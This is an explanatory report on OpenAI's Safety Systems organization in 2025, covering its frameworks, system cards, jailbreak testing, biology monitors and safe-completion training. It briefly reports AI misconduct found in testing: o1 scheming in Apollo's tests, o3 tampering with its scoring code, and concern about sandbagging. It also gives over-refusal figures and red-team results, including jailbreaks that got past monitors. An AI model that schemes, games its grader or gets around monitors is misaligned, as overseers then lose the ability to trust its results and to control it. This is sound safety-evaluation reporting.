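# OpenAI's Safety Systems organization under Johannes Heidecke, 2025

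## Safety Systems after Lilian Weng, and the release of GPT-4.5 (November 2024 to April 2025)

Safety Systems is the organization within OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, that trains models to follow safety policies, tests them before release and builds the safeguards around them. *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, an OpenAI job advertisement, gives the team's purpose as making AI models safe and dependable, both in themselves and in use. Johannes Heidecke led the organization from 2024 until July 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI signs most of its safety documents as a company, so there is much more public information about what the organization did than about what Heidecke personally decided.

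His predecessor was Lilian Weng, who joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on robotics before helping set up the team that builds safety systems for the GPT models. Under Weng the team grew to more than 80 researchers, scientists and policy experts, according to AIChief's *Another Exit at OpenAI*. In November 2024 she announced on X that she was leaving after almost seven years and that her last day would be 15 November, according to *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, by the Indonesian news site VOI. AI News reported that OpenAI was still working out how to replace her. Several other safety leaders had already left that year, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the "superalignment" team on controlling future systems, and Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Transformer's *Yet another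 AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

### Heidecke's appointment

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes his work as covering model alignment, rule-based reward systems (which score a model's answers against written rules during training) and tests for dangerous capabilities. With Weng and four others, he also wrote *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper on training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict.

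Heidecke most likely took over at the very end of 2024, though the month is less certain than the year. WIRED reported in July 2026 that he took over after Weng left, and the unfinished transition plan of November 2024 fits that account better than an earlier handover. But he could have taken over when Weng was promoted. OpenAI listed her as head of Safety Systems in May 2024, but by November her title was vice president of research and safety, and VOI called her the team's former head. By 27 February 2025 OpenAI listed Heidecke under "Executive Leadership" in the credits for GPT-4.5, and in April the Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) gave his title as Head of Safety Systems.

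### Who decides on a release

Safety Systems did not make the final decision on whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the procedure, including rules for measuring whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm or death for many people. A separate Preparedness team built and ran the tests for dangerous capabilities and sent a monthly report to management, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff from across the company. The team consulted others, including Safety Systems, on which safeguards to recommend. The SAG weighed the evidence, and its chair passed a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

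The chief executive or a delegate then made the decision. Leadership appointed the SAG's members and could decide without them; OpenAI specified that the group had no power to "filibuster". The board could reverse the decision.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the Paris AI summit in February, described how the company divided its day-to-day safety work. Safety and alignment research teams worked on the models, while "platform safety" teams wrote the usage policies, watched for misuse and took action against accounts.

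The board's Safety and Security Committee sat above all of them. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the directors leading it and included Weng and four other senior staff. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with three other outside directors. TIME reported that Altman and the company's technical experts stepped down. The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI addressed its safety concerns. But it relied on company leadership to brief it on the test results, and it no longer included anyone from Safety Systems.

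### Preparedness changes hands

Two heads of the Preparedness team moved to other jobs in under a year. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan ran daily operations. In April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier on a team working on healthcare uses of AI.

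An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, which reported this history, that the company had restructured its safety organization, put "all governance" under the SAG, and spread the preparedness work across several teams. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the SAG for two months, so she would have started only a couple of weeks before GPT-4.5 came out. The spokesperson added that Candela had been closely involved in the revised framework, which OpenAI published that same day. One former employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Another said they could never tell which safety promises the company had made or who was carrying them out. Both former employees were anonymous, but OpenAI had not announced either change of head.

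Preparedness was probably part of Heidecke's Safety Systems organization by February 2025, although OpenAI had treated the two as separate, with separate heads, in 2023 and 2024. The GPT-4.5 credits list Patwardhan and Agarwal under "Safety Systems". A credits list is not an organization chart, but later evidence also places Preparedness in Safety Systems. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Data Scientist, Preparedness* calls the team "an important part of the Safety Systems org", and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that a new head of preparedness would sit within Safety Systems. OpenAI has given no date for the move, and it is unknown whether Candela reported to Heidecke.

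### The GPT-4.5 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025. Its gains came mainly from more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. OpenAI had instead trained its "reasoning" models, such as o1, to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, risks and safeguards.

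Under the first framework a card had to place the model on a four-step scale (low, medium, high, critical) in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. For CBRN threats the steps ran roughly as follows:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- **Medium:** it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.
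- **High:** it gives that help to anyone with basic training in the field, or enables an expert to develop a new threat.
- **Critical:** it gives that help to anyone at all, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people.

OpenAI was to run the same tests on the model with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if its risk score with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. The Safety Advisory Group rated it medium overall, which allowed its release.

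The full card, OpenAI (2025), gives the test results behind the ratings. One biology test consisted of long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59% without safeguards, depending on the stage, and 0% on every stage with them, because it refused to answer. The version with safeguards scored 72% on multiple-choice questions about hands-on know-how, above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%). It scored 18% when asked to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which roughly matches the definition of a medium rating.

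OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's cybersecurity risk as low based on its results on more than 100 hacking puzzles. With twelve attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level.

The other two ratings look less well supported. For persuasion, OpenAI had GPT-4.5 play two games against GPT-4o, the older general-purpose model in ChatGPT. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and got GPT-4o to hand over some money in 57% of conversations. In the other, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72% of the time. Both were the best results of any model in the comparison. But the framework defined high persuasion as matching "a country-wide change agent", and it is hard to see how OpenAI could use either game to distinguish a medium model from a high one. The sample scorecard in the 2023 framework had included hypothetical experiments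 on whether people changed their political beliefs. OpenAI said in the card that it was rethinking how to test for persuasion.

The low rating for autonomy is hard to reconcile with the framework's wording. One way for a model to reach medium was to complete well-specified coding tasks in a toy repository with basic tools. GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The SAG may have thought that too unreliable to count, but the card doesn't explain how it decided. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had welcomed the first framework while warning that it was vague in several places and depended on the company honoring its spirit. The GPT-4.5 ratings support his point about vagueness, since the framework described the levels in words and a committee had to judge how the tests' percentages matched them.

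### Refusals and jailbreaks

The rest of the safety testing covered ordinary misuse, the main work of Safety Systems. GPT-4.5 had gone through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and comply with the rest. A model trained this way can still comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and OpenAI used an automated grader to measure both problems. The score "not_unsafe" is the share of answers in which the grader found no violation of OpenAI's policies. "Not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process, that the model complied with.

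OpenAI wrote two of the prompt sets itself, a standard one and a harder "challenging" one. It took a third from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, choosing those that its moderation software scored as most toxic. A fourth, XSTest, is an academic set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI used one set from human testers and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. The StrongReject score counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, so it comes close to a worst case.

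| Test | What the score measures | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Standard set | not_overrefuse | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Challenging set | not_unsafe | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| WildChat | not_unsafe | 0.98 | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | not_overrefuse | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Text with images | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Text with images | not_overrefuse | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
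| Jailbreaks from human testers | accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject | safety against the top 10% of techniques | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "generally on par with GPT-4o", which is fair for the averages. But the model refused more than two-thirds of harmless requests that came with an image, and it resisted the best jailbreaks about as poorly as GPT-4o and far worse than o1. Although the average for the challenging set doesn't show it, GPT-4.5 also did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech (0.82 against 0.91) and on advice about both violent and non-violent crime. OpenAI checked its automated grader against a human expert for the biology questions, but it reported no such check for the refusal tests, which make up most of the table.

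The clearest improvement was in prioritizing conflicting instructions, the subject of Heidecke's 2024 paper. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 to follow the developer's system message over the user's messages. In one test, the system message instructed the model to act as a math tutor without giving away the answer, and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. GPT-4.5 withheld the answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1.

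For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused two sets of attacks from the testing of earlier products, o3-mini and deep research, on the grounds that models were still far from perfect on them. It did not commission new human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to 51% of one set and 46% of the other. Reusing old attacks makes it easy to compare models, but it can't reveal a weakness that only the new model has.

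### Outside testers and the altered card

Two outside groups examined GPT-4.5 before release. Apollo Research tested it for scheming (covert action against the developer's wishes) by telling it to pursue a goal at all costs in situations where deception would work best. Apollo judged the risk lower than for o1, which had schemed in all six tests. GPT-4.5 did not scheme in three of them.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had seven days with an earlier saved version of GPT-4.5. It ran what the card calls "quick experiments", using software tuned for o1, and placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of around 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI also showed METR some of its internal results, which METR found a promising way to check a developer's work. The card's METR section cautions that testing a model's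 capabilities after training supports only limited assurances, and that stronger ones might need tests during development and tests for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the GPT-4.5 evaluation as a partnership with OpenAI and notes that METR accepts no payment for such work.

A week was short but not unusual. The Substack writer miclchen found in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR also did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, in a single week. Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut it from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a "very fair" description.

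OpenAI also changed the card on release day. The first version introduced the dangerous-capability tests with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", a frontier model being one at the leading edge of what AI can do. It added that GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of those tests. OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line hours later, "for reasons unclear", according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also noted that the line was missing from the version linked in the launch post. OpenAI seems never to have explained the edit. None of the reported changes affected a test score or a rating.

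The "frontier" label still mattered in practice because OpenAI's promises to publish safety results applied to frontier models. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

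## Biological risk and the safeguards for o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (April to August 2025)

OpenAI replaced its rules on dangerous capabilities on 15 April 2025, seven weeks after it released GPT-4.5. The next day it released o3, a reasoning model that it judged to be just short of needing special safeguards in biology. In August it released GPT-5. GPT-5's reasoning model did about as well as o3 on biology tests, but OpenAI decided that this model needed the safeguards.

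### The April 2025 framework

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), two levels, High and Critical, replaced the old four-step scale. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" on the grounds that they had played no part in how it ran the process, although it had approved GPT-4.5 on a medium rating that February. High capability now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical that it creates a new kind of risk without precedent. OpenAI kept its financial measure of severe harm and put a number on the human one: thousands of people killed or gravely injured. For biology and chemistry the levels are:

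- **High:** the model gives novices (people with basic technical training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without people once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough. The definition of High is slightly narrower than the 2023 version, which also covered a model that enabled an expert to develop any new threat.

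OpenAI now tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", which also includes sandbagging and a model's ability to replicate itself. OpenAI studies these categories without setting thresholds for them.

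OpenAI made larger changes to how it judges safeguards. It stopped rerunning the capability tests with safeguards on, a 2023 method that it considered flawed and that had given GPT-4.5 its 0% scores in biology. Instead, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the evidence that the protection works. The SAG then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, without a numerical limit. OpenAI wrote that the SAG oversees the framework together with "the safety organization leader", who was probably Heidecke, though no name appears in the document.

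Critics objected most to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI therefore could not lower its requirements secretly, but if the rival had no safeguards, even weak ones would meet the last condition, so the main protection is OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

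Others criticized OpenAI for removing persuasion from the framework. OpenAI replied that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The con-artist games OpenAI used to test GPT-4.5 support that point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further), but he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

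### o3 and the time allowed for testing

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April as the first models under the new rules. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the SAG found that neither reached High in any category. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests, to find out what the models could do without their safety training. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% on each of the five stages of making a biological weapon, while the release versions refused all questions about operational planning. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on know-how, o3, like GPT-4.5, beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts but did not beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%.

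OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected models to become capable of the latter "in the near future".

A model below High does not need a Safeguards Report, but OpenAI added a new biology monitor anyway. The monitor is a separate reasoning model that reads conversations and can block an answer. OpenAI tested it on 309 unsafe conversations that red teamers had produced in about a thousand hours. It missed four, for a recall (the share of dangerous cases caught) of 98.7%. OpenAI noted that the test did not include adaptive attacks, in which someone changes strategy after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those. A determined attacker would change strategy, so the 98.7% is weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop the most worrying users.

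The release came five days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

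METR, an outside group, worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, according to OpenAI's web version of the system card. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives three weeks, which matches if OpenAI counted working days. That is at least twice as long as METR had for GPT-4.5, though METR spent most of it on earlier saved versions of the models. The US and UK government institutes for AI safety also had early access, but OpenAI did not report for how long.

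METR still found in that time that, in 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, o3 tampered with the code that scored it. METR repeated its concern about sandbagging and added that a model's outputs alone would not necessarily reveal it.

The new framework suggests that shorter testing was partly a deliberate choice. OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases called for automated tests that could keep up, with occasional, slower "deep dives" by experts to check them. This is reasonable for testing many similar models, but it makes a thorough outside review of any one release less likely.

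### The June forecast

On 18 June OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach High capability in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It admitted that its tests relied on hard-to-check assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. For dual-use requests, such as questions about virology or genetic engineering, it planned to give the public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the plan, and early versions of the safeguards were already running on o3.

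Heidecke explained the forecast to Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. OpenAI was concerned about what it calls "novice uplift", help that lets people without a background in biology do dangerous things. Heidecke said he was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well than about completely new ones.

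Heidecke also told Axios that "99% or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough for detecting and preventing harmful use, and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". The o3 monitor had caught 98.7% of a difficult set. He said that human monitoring and enforcement would have to catch whatever the automated systems missed, and do so quickly enough to prevent the harm.

### Treating two models as High without proof

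ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. It could search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High because, it argued, earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it without any single test showing this.

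The evidence from outside experts was mixed:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found the agent about as capable as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard literature questions correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap.
- Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

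The case for treating GPT-5 as High was weaker on capability and relied more on preparation. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August as a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and treated only the reasoning model as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking was still "on the cusp", and OpenAI made the decision mainly to prepare the organization for more capable updates.

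SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking similar to o3 overall. On its virology test, for example, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6%. On OpenAI's new test of fixing real laboratory errors, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. So OpenAI classed o3 as below High in April and gpt-5-thinking, with nearly the same biology results, as High in August. The High classification is easy to defend as a precaution, since applying safeguards too early mostly means extra spending and some refused questions, while applying them too late could lead to deaths. But the different classifications show that OpenAI's decision depended on its judgment and readiness as much as on any measured threshold.

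### The safeguards in order

OpenAI designed the safeguards for both products around two scenarios: a novice making a known biological threat, and an expert getting direct help with one. It assumed an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. It sorted biology content into three classes. "Weaponization" content has almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers practical help with engineering or growing self-replicating agents, which vaccine researchers may need. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations.

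The first safeguard is model training. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For GPT-5, it also used safe completions, a training method that rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer the safety policy allows.

A topical classifier, a fast model, then checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, the classifier passes the content to the reasoning monitor, which classifies the answer and determines whether the user may see it. Both run on all traffic for gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, and check the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

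Account enforcement is slower. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, check conversations for people trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans them, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police.

GPT-5 was the first High model in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. When a dangerous request arrives through the API, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or one of its customers sent it. OpenAI therefore added a field, "safety_identifier", that lets developers label each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of a whole company. The field was optional at first, but OpenAI said it would recommend using it after repeated harmful requests and might cut off developers who refused.

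OpenAI was building a trusted access program to give vetted biodefense and life-science organizations a version that answers dual-use questions in detail but still blocks requests for help with weaponization. The program had not opened when GPT-5 came out, so legitimate researchers faced the same limits as everyone else.

### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the training on its own, without the monitors, using two sets of difficult prompts. One came from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The other consisted mainly of dual-use and weaponization requests resembling real traffic. The table gives the not_unsafe scores:

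| Prompt set | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by expert red teamers | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| Resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 |

On the experts' prompts, 7.9% of gpt-5-thinking's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.1% of o3's. It did slightly worse than ChatGPT agent on the other set of prompts.

The topical classifier had a recall of 0.960 on a sample representing ordinary traffic. OpenAI had set its sensitivity so that recall would be at least 0.95. The reasoning monitor's recall was 0.838 on a much harder set, made up partly of jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. About a quarter of the conversations the classifier flagged were not about biology, and about a third of those the monitor flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the systems would miss less. It did not repeat the tests for GPT-5,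 because it used the same monitoring models.

Nineteen red teamers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for GPT-5 jailbreaks through the API and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information practically useful for developing a biological weapon, and said that the monitor would have blocked all three. On a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks (0.98%). OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

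These results are reassuring, but they also show how much the safeguards depend on the monitor, which usually blocked the attacks that got past the model's training. FAR.AI, a research group that tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours, had already warned OpenAI that monitoring could become a single point of failure. In 80 hours of testing GPT-5, the group found one possible way past the monitoring, though the answers obtained that way were much worse.

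The UK AI Security Institute got further, using information from OpenAI that ordinary attackers lack, including the content policy and the monitor's reasoning. The institute had found seven universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. On GPT-5, the institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training and one that got past every layer of safeguards, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing this attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned.

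OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about making two known biological agents, with and without the product. With it, their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and didn't find one, so there could still be a smaller one. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months in OpenAI's own scenario.

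### An illustrative calculation

The published rates can give a rough sense of how the layers combine. This example is only an illustration. Suppose that someone sends gpt-5-thinking the experts' hardest prompts, and that the layers fail independently. The model gives an unsafe answer to 0.079 of them. To stop such an answer, the classifier has to recognize it as biology and the monitor then has to recognize it as dangerous, which happens with probability 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80. The share that gets through is:

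0.079 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

This is not a real-world rate, because the three numbers come from three different test sets, two of them deliberately difficult, and ordinary users almost never send prompts like these. The failures are also probably not independent. An unusual prompt that causes the model to fail may also cause the monitor to fail, which would make the true figure higher. But the most dangerous answers may be the easiest to recognize, as with the three useful API jailbreaks, which would make it lower.

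Even so, 1.5% is about 1,500 times the "one in 100,000" that Heidecke had called insufficient. At 1.5% per attempt, someone who could keep trying would have an even chance of succeeding within about 45 attempts. Filters alone could hardly meet his standard, so the case for releasing GPT-5 depended on limiting how many times attackers could try.

OpenAI made essentially that case. It acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but considered the risk low enough. Its reasons were that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that bans would interrupt people looking for them, and that its bug bounty (rewards for reporting weaknesses) and rapid repair team would deal with those that became public. The SAG accepted the argument.

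There is some evidence that the bans work. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red teamers' traffic through its enforcement process. It says the process flagged every active red teamer for review and staff banned the accounts. But red teamers attack constantly and make little effort to look innocent. A patient attacker who spread requests over several accounts would be harder to catch. In the April framework, OpenAI had suggested measuring how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak and how many accounts a red teamer can create without detection, but neither system card reports those figures.

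## Safe completions and the other safety results for GPT-5 (August 2025)

GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI trained to handle potentially harmful requests through safe-completion training. Earlier models, including GPT-4.5 and o3, had gone through refusal training, which teaches a model to comply or decline depending on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), dated the day of GPT-5's release, describes safe-completion training. Heidecke isn't one of the paper's seven authors, but they thank him, among others, for help and feedback.

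### The weakness of refusal training

When a model judges requests by their apparent intent, its response depends heavily on how the user words them. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 a neutral, technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, and it gave a full answer with figures. When they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, o3 refused. A user with bad intentions could therefore have gotten the answer by using the neutral wording.

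The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which are common in biology and cybersecurity. A general answer may be harmless even when a detailed one would be dangerous, but a model that can only comply fully or refuse can't give just the general answer. OpenAI's policy researchers therefore had to choose between blocking whole subjects, such as virology, and risking that the model would reveal dangerous details.

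When asked the neutral fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This is safer than o3's answer but less useful to an honest fireworks technician. GPT-5 can't tell who is asking any better than o3 can. Safe completions mostly help honest users when an older model would have refused and GPT-5 can give part of an answer.

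### How the training works

The method builds on "deliberative alignment", which OpenAI used for o1 and o3 to teach models to reason about its written policies before answering. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. OpenAI produces them as follows:

1. It takes a prompt and attaches the written policy for the relevant kind of harm, with an instruction to consult it.
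2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer.
3. Another model checks the answer against the policy, and OpenAI discards unsafe examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

The new model therefore learns to apply the policy without being given the text. It also learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it, the model gives general guidance without operational details. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. In one training example, a user asks about walking out of a shop with earbuds they haven't paid for. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

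The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Now two separate models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it commits a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, *h*, can be high for either of two reasons: the answer does what the user asked, or it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

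r = h × s

The following scores are invented, but they show how the formula works:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A refusal that offers no help earns only slightly more than the unsafe answer, while the partial answer earns six times as much as the refusal. Training therefore pushes the model to find something useful it can safely offer.

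However, the formula doesn't make safety an absolute limit. If the full answer violated the policy only slightly and had a safety score of 0.7, it would earn 0.63, more than the safe partial answer. In this example, the full answer earns more whenever its safety score is above two-thirds. OpenAI wants the model to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, so the safety scorer has to penalize even fairly small violations heavily.

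OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old version, the model refused if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier to carry out. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but not a usable guide. The user's intent still matters if they state it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give to other people.

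### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymized prompts from real ChatGPT use. Two-thirds concerned illicit behavior, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. Each tested model answered every prompt four times. The researchers used models to check the answers against OpenAI's policies and to rate the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

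The first of two comparisons was between two models similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data, but one had refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second comparison was between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

In the matched pair, safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left its safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. Answers can gain that much without assisting a malicious request, because a bare refusal scores 1, a response with safety advice scores 2 and one with useful, appropriate alternatives scores 3. Gpt-5-thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

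The researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each one.

| Human rating | Matched pair: safe completions | Matched pair: refusals | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

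The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also gave the safe-completion model the lowest safety rating a third less often than the model it was matched with, and gave gpt-5-thinking that rating half as often as o3.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The matched models were about equally safe, but the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful. When gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer, the harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. Because gpt-5-thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, those with moderate or high harm fell even further as a share of all answers.

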